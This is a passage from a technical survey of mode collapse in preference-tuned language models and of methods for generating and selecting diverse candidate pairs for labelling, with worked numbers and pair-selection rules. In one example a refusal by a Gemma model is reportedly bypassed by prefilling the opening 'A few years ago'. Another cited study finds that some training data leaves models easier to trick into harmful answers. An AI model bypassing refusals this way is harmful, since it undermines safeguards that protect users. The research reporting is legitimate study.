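Think, the reasoning version, was fine-tuned on some 2.3 million worked answers written by two other models. It lost most of its variety at that stage, leaving little for DPO to remove. Instruct was fine-tuned on a broader set of sources and lost much more at the DPO stage. Its developers started it from the fine-tuned Think model, so the 38% is a net figure. The second round of fine-tuning, on the broader data, typically restored about 40% of the variety the first had removed. This is some evidence that the breadth of the examples matters, although retraining a collapsed model could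 have had its own effects.

RL-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept nearly all of the base model's variety. This is evidence against the claim that maximising reward must collapse a policy, at least over training runs of ordinary length. On grade-school mathematics, however, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's variety during the reinforcement learning stage, as one would expect if most correct answers use the same method.

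Another measure estimates how many effectively different answers a set contains. By this measure, the 16 samples contained about 3.4 different answers for the base model and 1.8 for the finished models. On grade-school mathematics the figure was 1.3. In Think's stories, the wording became more varied while the meanings became more alike. A score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A collector who screened these candidates by counting shared words would therefore have concluded that variety was increasing.

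Part of the loss of variety comes from wrong answers disappearing. Karouzos and colleagues separated this part out by measuring variety among correct answers alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, but on short programming problems only 38% did. Losing wrong programs is good for the finished model, but it deprives people collecting feedback of useful contrasts, because two correct programs are usually more alike than a correct one and a broken one.

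These results come from one family of models at one size, and they do not show what happened to Olmo 3's own preference labels. Its developers drew many of the labelled pairs from two models of different sizes, so they did not depend on one narrow policy for both responses. A developer who samples both candidates from a model like Think would start collecting comparisons after the model's answers had already lost most of their variety.

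### Models that vary too much

Karouzos and colleagues compare a model with an earlier version of itself, which doesn't show how much variety the model should have. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare models with people. They calculate the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to a prompt are the same, and divide the model's probability by the human one. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as the people it should resemble.

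On three large opinion surveys, three of the four small instruction-tuned models tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. On programming problems, where similarity was measured by the programs' structure, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. Both models from Google's Gemma family were too uniform, while both from Alibaba's Qwen family were more varied than human programmers. Tuned models therefore do not always show mode collapse. But the programming result may make the Qwen models look better than they are, because the human programs had all passed their tests, whereas the models' programs only had to parse as Python. Some of the extra variety could have come from mistakes.

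Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey. On the programming problems, models that had been too varied and models that had been too uniform both moved towards the human level. Mathematically, this is because the gap between the human and model collision probabilities can be no larger than the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. Fine-tuning on small datasets was less reliable. One Qwen model that began close to the human level on an American survey rose to a ratio of 2.2 before it recovered.

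This is consistent with the Olmo 3 results. Fine-tuning teaches a model the variety in its examples, and two teacher models provide less variety than thousands of survey respondents. More varied examples don't fix the preference stage, where the objective causes the sharpening and collecting more labels doesn't remove it.

How alike two answers seem also depends on the measure. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how similar 90 pairs of responses were in meaning and form. Similarity between whole-response embeddings correlated at only 0.42 with the ratings for meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched individual sentences. The embedding measure was almost unrelated to the ratings for form. Answers to the same question share a topic, which is enough to bring their embeddings close together. This affects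 the Olmo 3 comparison less because it uses the same questions at every stage, but a fixed similarity threshold could easily misclassify a pair.

Qiu and colleagues also used 25 measures to compare models released between 2024 and 2026. The distance between answers from the same model changed significantly on 22 measures, and on 17 of those the answers became more alike. Different models grew further apart on 14 of 21 measures. A collector who draws both candidates from one current model is therefore likely to see more repetition than two years ago.

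### The loop from one round to the next

Many developers collect labels in rounds and sample each new batch from the latest policy. In the example of responses A and B, the developer might use each round's tuned policy as the reference model for the next, while people still prefer A 60% of the time. Out of 10,000 sampled pairs per round, about 5,000 would compare A with B in the first round, 335 in the second and 6 in the third. With six labels, there is an 18% chance that most of them favour B. If an earlier round had settled on the wrong response, each later round would include fewer comparisons that could correct it.

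*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a milder version of this in practice. It studies models that judge their own responses and then train on those judgements by DPO, over repeated rounds. The preferred and rejected responses improve together, and the difference between their internal representations shrinks. When the researchers kept the rejected responses from the original model and chose preferred ones with the help of a later version, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 29% of comparisons on a standard test instead of 20%. Because they changed both halves of the pair, the wider contrast may not explain the whole gain.

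Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out when such a loop ends in collapse. They study identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses the probability of winning directly instead of converting it into a Bradley-Terry score. For a fixed set of possible responses, each round gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \propto \pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\, e^{\,\eta\, w_t(i)}.$$

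Here $\alpha$ sets how far the reference model follows the current policy, not the taste for typical text as before. At 0 the reference stays fixed, and at 1 the developer replaces it with the latest policy every round. The update strength $\eta$ is the inverse of the KL weight. The last term, $w_t(i)$, is the probability that response $i$ beats a sampled rival. A fraction $\lambda$ of the rivals come from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source.

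In the 60% example, A's chance of winning is always 0.1 higher than B's, whatever the mixture of rivals. With an even original reference and $\eta$ at 10, the policy settles at 73% A if the reference never moves, 88% if $\alpha$ is 0.5, and 99.995% if $\alpha$ is 0.9. If $\alpha$ is 1, the share of A keeps rising towards 100% and never settles.

Chen and colleagues prove the general version for preferences that form one consistent ranking, where the higher of two responses wins more often the further apart they are, as in the Bradley-Terry model. When $\alpha$ is 1, the policy always ends up producing only the top-ranked response. When $\alpha$ is below 1 and some but not all rivals come from the current policy, the guaranteed share of the top response approaches 100% as $\eta\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ grows, with the mixture of rivals held fixed. A large ratio is sufficient but not necessary, since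 the two-response policy above concentrates just as much when $\lambda$ is zero.

With more than two possible responses, the measured gap between any two depends on what they are compared against. Suppose A, B and C have Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 0 and −3. Against C, A wins 98% of the time and B wins 95%, so they look nearly equal. Against B, A wins 73% of the time, while a copy of B wins 50%. Once a policy stops producing C, more of the comparisons are against B, which widens A's measured lead and makes the next policy favor A even more. This effect depends on the training method, because some objectives have the same optimum whichever responses the developer samples, provided that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and labels are unlimited.

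If preferences are cyclic, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the policy may keep cycling instead of collapsing. Chen and colleagues show that the process converges for any preferences if $\alpha$ and $\eta\lambda$ are small enough, but it can converge to a very narrow policy. In the two-response example, setting $\alpha$ to 0.9, $\eta$ to 10 and $\lambda$ to 0.1 satisfies their stability condition, yet the policy still converges to 99.995% A.

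They also ran the equations on 4,924 consistently ranked sets of four responses, with preferences calculated from the HelpSteer ratings. Raising either $\alpha$ or the product $\eta\lambda$ drove the policies close to a single response. The simulations used known preferences and a fixed set of answers, so no language model could write new ones. Because the results combine $\eta$ and $\lambda$ into one number, they also cannot show how much harm on-policy sampling does by itself.

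On-policy sampling can improve the pairs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified form of DPO in which the starting model rarely produces the best responses. A fixed dataset then contains few comparisons that involve them, so learning is slow. If the developer updates the policy after a first batch, good responses turn up more often in the second, and its labels are more informative. But the same shift can later make the sampled responses too alike to give a useful comparison.

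## Generating candidates that differ

Preference labels directly change the scores of sampled responses only. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) derive how one step of DPO changes a response's score. The change grows with how often the response appears in the labelled pairs, and with the gap between its true chance of winning and the chance that the current policy gives it. The probability of a response that never appears can still change, because the policy uses the same parameters for every response. In one of their experiments, a response close in meaning to the winner became more probable along with it.

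Suppose a collapsed policy gives answer A 98% of the time and answer B 2% of the time. A pool of 16 candidates includes at least one B only 28% of the time, compared with 87% for a pool of 100. The extra candidates take more computing time but need no extra labels. Most of the collector's other options are meant to make B more common.

### Raising the temperature

The simplest change is to sample at a higher temperature. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 98% and 2% at temperature 1, or odds of 49 to 1. A temperature of $T$ changes those odds to $49^{1/T}$ to 1. The probabilities become about 93% and 7% at temperature 1.5, and 87.5% and 12.5% at temperature 2. The chance that two samples differ at this token rises from 4% to 13% and then to 22%.

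Most of the tens of thousands of tokens in a model's vocabulary would be wrong at any given point. A thousand of these poor tokens might together have just 0.1% of the probability at temperature 1, but raising the temperature increases their share.

| Temperature | Common good token | Rarer good token | 1,000 poor tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.9% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 85% | 6.4% | 8.6% |
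| 2 | 46% | 6.6% | 47% |

Raising the temperature from 1.5 to 2 barely raises the probability of the rarer good token, while the poor tokens end up with almost half of the total probability. The model risks picking a poor token at every position in a response.

The usual way to avoid sampling poor tokens is to discard unlikely ones first, as Asghari and colleagues did when they kept only the top five. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of a tenth, the rarer good token is kept at temperature 2 because it is a seventh as likely as the top token. Each poor token is about a thousandth as likely and is discarded, so the split between the two good tokens returns to 87.5% and 12.5%.

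Without such a cut, text soon becomes incoherent as the temperature rises. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), a study of cultural norms in language models, most models wrote incoherent responses at temperature 2. At 1.5, the open models wrote readable text but broke the required format so often that the researchers lost over 70% of the responses. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that an OLMo model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the variety of its training data, but its text then fitted the data worse in other ways. Raising the temperature works better for short answers. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which tested two models on survey questions, a higher temperature relieved much of the collapse but produced more invalid answers.

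A heavily tuned model may hardly respond to temperature. If one token has 99.99% of the probability, doubling the temperature still leaves it with 99%. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tested this on the Instruct version of Olmo 3 after each stage of its training. They showed a small judge model one story and asked which of two others had a narrative more similar to it. Self-similarity is how often the judge picked a story by the model that wrote the first one, when one was available. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, self-similarity fell from 99.2% to 76.9% for the checkpoint that had only had supervised fine-tuning. It changed little for the checkpoints that had also gone through DPO or reinforcement learning. The test stopped at 1.0, and the judge agreed with people on only 77% of a sample of such choices, but the contrast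 between the checkpoints is large.

Karouzos and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they lowered the temperature. Reducing it from 1.0 to 0.6 in the base model, while excluding fewer unlikely tokens, cut the variety in meaning by 11%, compared with 62% from fine-tuning on worked answers.

More randomness in the tokens does not always make the content more varied. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes conversations between models in which the meaning generally changed most at intermediate temperatures, and less at zero and at the highest setting.

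Two studies measured the effect on the trained policy. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected five responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model and used DPO to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the best and worst. In its temperature test, a much larger Qwen model wrote the opening of each response, four tokens by default, and Gemma wrote the rest at the temperature shown below. The study also measured how consistent the responses were with the policy by comparing each token's probability with the probability that the policy's own choices usually have. This measure is generally above 0.9 for on-policy data and below 0.6 for text from other models. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a reference model's answers.

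| Temperature | Consistency with the policy | Reward gap, best to worst | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 70.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.0153 | 71.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.0157 | 72.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.0162 | 70.6% |

The average reward stayed the same, so raising the temperature over this range widened the gap by 9% without making the responses worse. Wang, Li and colleagues explain the peak at 0.7 as a compromise between pairs that are too alike and tokens that the policy would not normally choose. That is plausible, but the win rates differ by less than two points, and on a test of this size much of that difference could be due to chance.

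Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, sampled from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model at much higher temperatures. Predicted rewards shifted lower as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 2 and 3. For the training runs, they drew four responses per prompt and again paired the best with the worst. The average reward fell from −9.44 at temperature 1 to −10.56 at 2 and −10.77 at 3, and the win rate after training did not improve (26.9%, 26.8% and 26.2%, respectively). Li and Khashabi read the responses and found that most were different but often worse.

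### Asking for variety

A collector can instead ask the model for something different, as Li and Khashabi also did. After the first response, they kept asking for another that differed from all the previous ones in tone, strategy, structure or some other respect, until they had four. The policy they trained on these pairs won 21.4% of its comparisons, down from 24.4% before any preference training. Once a model has given its best answer, asking for a different one may leave it with only worse options, and the average reward, −10.75, was about as low as at temperature 3.

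Thennal D K and Hatzel showed each model all the stories so far, including those by other models, and told it to write one as different from them as possible. Self-similarity fell, but the stories remained much closer to one another than to human-written ones.

Verbalized sampling, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose for mode collapse, prompts the model for several answers at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The model might list one joke with a probability of 0.35 and another with 0.25, and the collector then samples from the list. A collapsed policy may give the same coffee joke every time it is asked for one. When it is asked for five, its preference for typical replies favours variety, because a list that repeats the same joke would be unusual.

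Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling seems to come from asking for a list, and the stated probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to a question. When the models could give up to 50 answers, a small Llama model covered 89.8% of the possible answers with probabilities and 88.6% without. GPT-4o covered 84.3% with them and 89.8% without.

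Other prompts keep the request the same but change what comes before the answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists several, including one that inserts random strings to add variation. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) had models think in a mixture of languages before they answered. Over 15 samples, this gave as much variety at temperature 1 as thinking in English did at temperature 2, so it avoids some of the damage that a high temperature does.

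All these methods make the data less on-policy. If $z$ is the added instruction, the model samples from $\pi(y \mid x, z)$, but in ordinary use it is given only the prompt $x$. A response that was likely after "give a different answer" may be very unlikely without that request. Answers from one list also depend on one another, because the model conditions on the first four jokes when it writes the fifth.

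### Choosing the content before the wording

High temperature mostly changes wording because most tokens in a response concern wording. *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) separates the choice of content from the choice of wording. The model first writes a short intent, such as a few keywords or a one-line summary, at a high temperature. It then writes the response from the prompt and the intent at a lower temperature. For the goldfish poem, one intent might be "rhyming, hopeful, view from the bowl" and another "forgetful, every lap is new". Changing one word of the intent can change the whole poem, while the lower temperature in the second step keeps the poem coherent.

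Their reasoning uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random choice is. For an intent $i$ and a response $r$ written from it,

$$H(r) = H(i) + H(r \mid i) - H(i \mid r).$$

The first term is the variety of intents, the second is the variety of responses to a given intent, and the third is how uncertain the intent remains to someone who has read the response. Raising the temperature of the first step increases the first term. Raising the temperature of the second step increases the second term but also the third, since a response sampled at a very high temperature no longer reflects its intent.

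On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the method solved 30 of 182 problems on the first attempt, compared with 34 for direct sampling, but 55 within ten attempts, compared with 48. It also produced at least one wrong answer on 175 problems, compared with 161. Someone collecting comparisons wants pools that contain both a correct program and a wrong one. From these totals, the method must have produced at least 48 such pools, while direct sampling could have produced between 27 and 48.

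On a mathematics test, intents written as dense summaries before each step raised first-attempt accuracy from 60% to 70.5%, but one-word intents lowered it to 35%.

Ahmed and colleagues also added keyword intents to an existing preference dataset and trained a Qwen model on it with DPO. At every level of semantic entropy, the new model's responses had higher predicted reward than those of a model trained with ordinary DPO. Of 14 automatic ratings for undesirable traits, five improved, mostly those for coherence and content, and five for toxicity got worse. A more varied pool of candidates can include responses that nobody wants to release, although human labels on them may be useful. The experiment used existing labels, so it is not direct evidence that pairs generated this way are more useful for training.

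Developers can also train the model itself to vary the content of its candidates. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to vary its samples on demand, and *Forty Shades of Blue* trains one to give a different kind of answer for each of several special tokens. Both methods require an extra training stage before comparisons begin.

### Drawing on several models

Models with different training tend to respond differently, so pairing their responses gives contrasts that neither model would produce alone. *Users as Annotators* (2025) takes its pairs from two models, which may be two versions of one family or two checkpoints from one training run. Meta used two variants of its model to collect comparisons for Llama 2. UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 60,000 prompts, took its responses from a pool of 17 models, and the ActiveUltraFeedback project later used 30.

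A mixed pool usually has a wider range of quality, which widens the reward gaps. If one model is much better, though, most of its wins are predictable and teach little. Responses from other models are also off-policy. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on pairs written entirely by the larger Qwen model, the win rate was 65.8%, compared with 68.4% for pairs written entirely by Gemma, even though Qwen's responses had higher predicted rewards. With pairs from another large model, Athene-70B, the win rate was only 57.2%. But a Mistral model that had had little tuning learned more from the larger model's pairs than from its own, perhaps because they conflicted less with what it had already learned.

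Their own method, which they also used in the temperature test, is a compromise in which the larger model writes only the first two to eight tokens of each response and the policy writes the rest. In one example, Gemma refused to describe a specific event when it wrote the whole response, but gave a detailed account after the opening "A few years ago". These mixed responses were almost as consistent with the policy as those it wrote alone (0.90 against 0.91), and the win rate rose to 71.9%. The average quality of the responses also rose, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from greater contrast.

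Li and Khashabi compared on-policy pairs of complete responses with off-policy pairs from the pool of other models, keeping the training method and the number of pairs fixed. On-policy pairs gave Llama 3.1 a win rate 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 points higher on coding. Off-policy pairs did 2.9 points better on creative writing and 3.3 points better on personal recommendations. Writing and recommendation tasks have many acceptable answers, and a collapsed policy leaves out most of them. Li and Khashabi then drew responses from both sources with equal probability. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama 3.1 and for Tulu 3, a model with less tuning. HelpSteer2 is a later version of the HelpSteer dataset.

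| Starting model and prompts | Other models' responses | Own responses | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1, HelpSteer2 | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |
| Tulu 3, UltraFeedback | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tulu 3, HelpSteer2 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |

The mixture won in all four cases, and on UltraFeedback an even split beat the other proportions Li and Khashabi tried. They suggest that the other models' responses help because they add variety. Those responses may also help because they are better. The mixture's average predicted reward was −3.39, far above the −9.44 of Llama's own responses at temperature 1.

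When the two responses in a pair come from different models, their style can also reveal which model wrote which. Suppose one model wins 80% of its comparisons with another. A reward model that learns to recognise the first model's style will predict 80% of the labels correctly without learning anything else about quality. If the developer always marks the stronger model's response as the winner, style alone predicts every label.

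Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found that taking candidates from other models can make a model less safe. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by DPO and varied only where the pairs came from. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. When they trained on safety prompts and then tried to trick the models into harmful answers, the models trained on their own best and worst responses resisted most often. Models trained on pairs that a reward model chose from several models' responses resisted less often, and those trained on pairs that set an outside response (from GPT-4o, a larger open model or a person) against the model's own resisted least often.

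When GPT-4o supplied the winning responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could easily tell winners from losers. Both results suggest that the policy had learnt to imitate a style. The evidence is partly correlational, because GPT-4o's responses differ from a small model's in much more than style. Anyone collecting feedback can run the same classifier before training. If it separates winners from losers almost perfectly, the responses probably contain clues to which model wrote them. Using each model for both winners and losers makes those clues less useful for predicting the winner, but they will still help if one model wins more often.

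The Olmo 3 recipe has this weakness by design, because it labels a large model's response as better than a small one's. The results on general tests suggest why the recipe can still work well, and the safety results suggest where to check it.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

When all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, someone collecting feedback can pair one of them with an answer to a different prompt. The Bradley-Terry model allows this as long as all answers have scores on one scale. Sun and colleagues prove that cross-prompt pairs have larger reward gaps on average than pairs from the same prompt. For example, suppose answer quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and the average quality for each prompt is also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average gap is then about 1.13 within a prompt and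 1.60 across prompts. They also prove, under fairly general assumptions, that annotators make fewer mistakes on cross-prompt pairs.

One study tested comparisons between responses to different prompts, using six language models and prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. In the main test, two responses were sampled for each prompt, then either compared with each other or paired at random across prompts. With 40,000 labels of each kind, the cross-prompt labels produced better reward models.

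Their two artificial datasets help explain the result. Cross-prompt comparison helped greatly with pairs of middle-ranked responses, but made little difference with pairs of the best and worst, and did no obvious harm. Across all the tests, the benefit was greatest where the average gap within prompts was smallest. Random pairs had gaps nearly as small as the middle-ranked pairs, so Sun and colleagues expect the method to help in ordinary practice.

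But the annotators in these experiments were reward models, which already score every response on one scale. A person choosing between a goldfish poem and an answer about taking medicine with food has no obvious scale to use. Shen and colleagues argue that the comparison makes sense if people judge by a single underlying score, and that it is easy when the prompts differ by a word that doesn't change the meaning. They also accept that the score may vary so much between prompts that what a reward model learns on one doesn't carry over to another. It is therefore safer to start with answers to paraphrases of one question than with answers to unrelated questions.

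Even if the labels are accurate, some of the wider gap reflects one prompt being easier to answer well, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt. DPO has a further problem, because $Z(x)$ cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt. With prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$, the difference $\beta\log Z(x_1) - \beta\log Z(x_2)$ remains, and it takes too much computation to calculate. Cross-prompt labels therefore suit a separate reward model better than standard DPO.

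### Checking a pool before paying for labels

Measuring the candidates is much cheaper than labeling them, whichever method a collector uses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends tracking the entropy of responses, the share of distinct word sequences and the width of the reward distribution, and treating all three falling at once as a sign of collapse. Tracking only one measure can mislead. When Karouzos and colleagues lowered the base model's temperature, a measure of distinct word sequences fell by 18% and embedding distance by 11%, but a measure based on whether answers contradict one another fell by only 3%.

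The easiest way to check whether candidates differ in content is to measure the average distance between their embeddings. No single threshold works for every task. Across 13 models, Karouzos and colleagues found an average distance of 0.11 for answers to algebra problems and 0.40 for stories. Length does not explain the difference, since two tasks with answers of about 140 words had averages of 0.13 and 0.26. A collector should compare each pool of candidates with other pools for the same kind of prompt.

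A pair of very different candidates isn't necessarily useful. Li and Khashabi used several rules to select between 10% and 50% of UltraFeedback's pairs, then trained on the selected pairs. Selecting the pairs with the highest total reward worked better than selecting the least similar pairs at every size except the largest.

For long texts, it helps to extract the content before computing embeddings. Thennal D K and Hatzel had GPT-5 reduce each story to its themes, actions and outcomes, then computed embeddings from the result. Similarity judgements based on these embeddings agreed with people's judgements 82% of the time, close to the 86% agreement between people. But when the task was to choose which of two stories, each by a different model, was more similar to a story by a person, agreement fell to 50%, no better than chance.

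Grouping the answers by entailment, then counting the groups or computing the semantic entropy, catches differences that embeddings miss. Testing every pair among 16 candidates in both directions takes 240 checks, though comparing each answer with one member of each group takes fewer. Pools being compared should be the same size, because the semantic entropy of $n$ samples cannot exceed $\log n$, which is 2.08 for eight samples and 2.71 for fifteen. The method works best on short answers, because two long responses nearly always differ in some detail and a strict test may put each response in its own group.

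The third check is to score every candidate with the current reward model and measure the spread of the scores. It is the only one of the three that concerns quality, but it detects only differences that the reward model has already learnt to score. If the model hasn't learnt to detect a particular factual error, it may give the same score to a correct answer and one containing that error, even though a human label would be most useful for that pair.

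The table shows what each check would probably find for four pairs.

| Pair | Embedding distance | Distinct meanings | Spread of predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." | Small | 1 | Small |
| "Take this with food" and "Do not take this with food" | Small | 2 | Large only if the reward model knows the medicine |
| The two goldfish poems | Moderate | 2 | Small |
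| A correct answer and gibberish | Large | 2 | Large |

Sampling at a high temperature produces many pairs that contain gibberish. These pairs pass every check, but labeling them would provide almost no information. A collector can remove most of them by dropping candidates that score far below the policy's usual range, and look for the rest by reading a few dozen pairs before ordering thousands of labels.

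## Rules for choosing which pair to label

In active query selection, a collector chooses pairs by how informative their labels are likely to be. The collector samples a pool of candidates for each prompt, scores every candidate with several reward models, uses a rule based on the scores to pick one pair, and asks a person to label it. After a batch of labels, the collector retrains the reward models and uses them to score the next pools.

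*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) runs this loop on pools that contain one response from each of 30 open models. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) draws 100 candidates from one small model, which gives 4,950 possible pairs per prompt, and updates after every 32 labels. Scoring so many pairs takes little compute because a frozen language model reads each candidate only once, and the reward models are small networks that run on its output.

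### One pool, four candidates

Suppose a pool has four candidates, and three reward models score them as follows. A' is a near-copy of A.

| Candidate | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A' | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| C | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The models differ only on B. For a pair $y_1, y_2$, model $m$ predicts that $y_1$ wins with probability $p_m = \sigma(r_m(y_1) - r_m(y_2))$, and $\bar p$ is the average of the three predictions.

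The baseline is to choose a pair at random, which needs no reward models and would pick A and A' one time in six. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' version, the collector samples two responses from the policy and redraws the second only if it is identical to the first, so a pair like "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would be kept.

The entropy rule selects the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict, by maximising

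$$H(\bar p) = -\bar p \log_2 \bar p - (1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p).$$

Entropy is 1 bit for an even split and 0 for a certain outcome. The near-duplicate pair, A and A', scores 0.998 bits, and the pair that the models disagree about, A and B, scores 1.000. The rule barely separates them because it uses only the average prediction, which is close to 50% for both.

The variance rule measures disagreement directly:

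$$V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m - \bar p)^2,$$

where $M$ is the number of reward models. All three models give A a 47.5% chance against A', so the variance is zero. Against B they give A chances of 82%, 50% and 18%, and the variance is 0.067. Dwaracherla and colleagues call this rule infomax.

Some versions use only each model's predicted winner, so they select near-duplicates again. Suppose two models scored A' slightly above A and the third scored it slightly below. The votes would split two to one, the most disagreement possible among three models, even though each model's predicted probability would be close to 0.5. The variance of those probabilities would be only about 0.0006.

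Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, recommend a third measure, the information gain:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

The first term is how uncertain the collector is about the answer. The second is how uncertain the person would be on average if one of the reward models were exactly right about that person's preferences. A pair scores well if the collector cannot predict the choice but the person would find it easy. For A against A', the two terms are equal, so the gain is zero. For A against B, the gain is 1 − 0.79, or 0.21 bits.

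### Rules that look for the best answer or the widest gap

The rules so far ignore candidate quality. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that infomax can use labels to refine the score of a response that earlier labels have shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling concentrates on candidates that might be the best. The collector picks a reward model at random and takes the candidate it scores highest, then keeps picking models until one scores a different candidate highest, and pairs the two. If several tries fail, the collector chooses the second candidate at random. Models 1 and 2 score A' highest and model 3 scores B highest, so the pair is nearly always A' and B.

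This works well here because all the models rank the near-copy and the original in the same order. If model 2 had scored A slightly above A', the three favourites would have been A', A and B, and the rule would have paired A with A' a third of the time. As the reward models learn which answers are bad, their favourites tend to be good answers of similar quality. Melikidze and colleagues found that their datasets built with this rule often compared two strong responses, which gave weak supervision.

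*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes a hybrid method that picks the first candidate by Thompson sampling, then chooses either a strong rival at random or the rival for which the predicted outcome varies most.

The largest-gap rule, by contrast, picks the pair that maximises $\bar r(y_1) - \bar r(y_2)$, where $\bar r$ is the average score over the reward models. Here it picks A' and C, with a gap of 5.1. All three models already give A' a 99.4% chance of winning, so a label would provide almost no new information.

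Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules that keep the wide gap but allow for uncertainty. Double reversed Thompson sampling takes the favourite of one randomly drawn model and the least favourite of another. In this pool that means A' and C two thirds of the time and B and C otherwise. Their other rule, DeltaUCB, maximises the optimistic gap,

$$\big[\bar r(y_1) + c\,\delta(y_1)\big] - \big[\bar r(y_2) - c\,\delta(y_2)\big],$$

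where $\delta(y)$ is the standard deviation of a candidate's score across the reward models and $c$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. B's standard deviation is 1.22. With $c$ at 1, B could be as good as 3.22, which is 6.22 above C, so the rule picks B and C.

| Pair | Entropy (bits) | Variance | Information gain (bits) | Average gap | Optimistic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A' | 0.998 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
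| A, B | 1.000 | 0.067 | 0.210 | 0 | 1.2 |
| A', B | 0.999 | 0.067 | 0.209 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| A, C | 0.058 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| A', C | 0.053 | 0 | 0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| B, C | 0.097 | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 5.0 | 6.2 |

The gap rules are meant to choose pairs for training the policy, even though those pairs seem to teach the reward models little. Melikidze and colleagues build on the theory that the difference between two responses matters more than their quality, and their comparisons favour wide gaps for training a policy. At the start of DPO, the policy gives A' and C equal chances of being preferred, whatever the reward models predict, so the label still produces a large update. A collector might still reasonably ask why a person should provide that label when three reward models already agree on it.

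### Uncertain scores and uncertain comparisons

The optimistic gap can mislead when two candidates are alike, because it gives each one its own margin of uncertainty. Suppose the pool also contains D, a near-copy of B with scores of 0.6, 2.1 and 3.6. The scores for B and D vary widely across the models, but every model gives D a 52.5% chance of beating B, so a label on that pair would not help show which model is right.

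Melikidze and colleagues also test an infomax rule, but theirs differs from the variance rule above. It uses each candidate's separate bounds to compute the highest and lowest plausible chances of winning, then picks the pair with the widest range. With $c$ at 1, D's chance of beating B ranges from 9% to 93%, while A's chance of beating B ranges only from 23% to 77%, so the rule would choose D and B, the near-duplicates.

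Bounding the two scores separately wrongly treats their errors as independent. If a reward model scores B too high, it probably scores D too high as well, and the shared error cancels in the comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding the same constant to all of one model's scores changes none of its predictions, but it can widen every separate bound. Taking the variance of $p_m$, or of the score gap, avoids the problem.

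### Choosing by the text alone

A collector with no labels yet has no reward model to consult. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, choose candidates from their wording and meaning instead. Their method, AEPO, looks for responses that represent the pool but differ from each other. For a pair, it maximises

$$\mathrm{rep}(y_1) + \mathrm{rep}(y_2) - \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(y_1, y_2).$$

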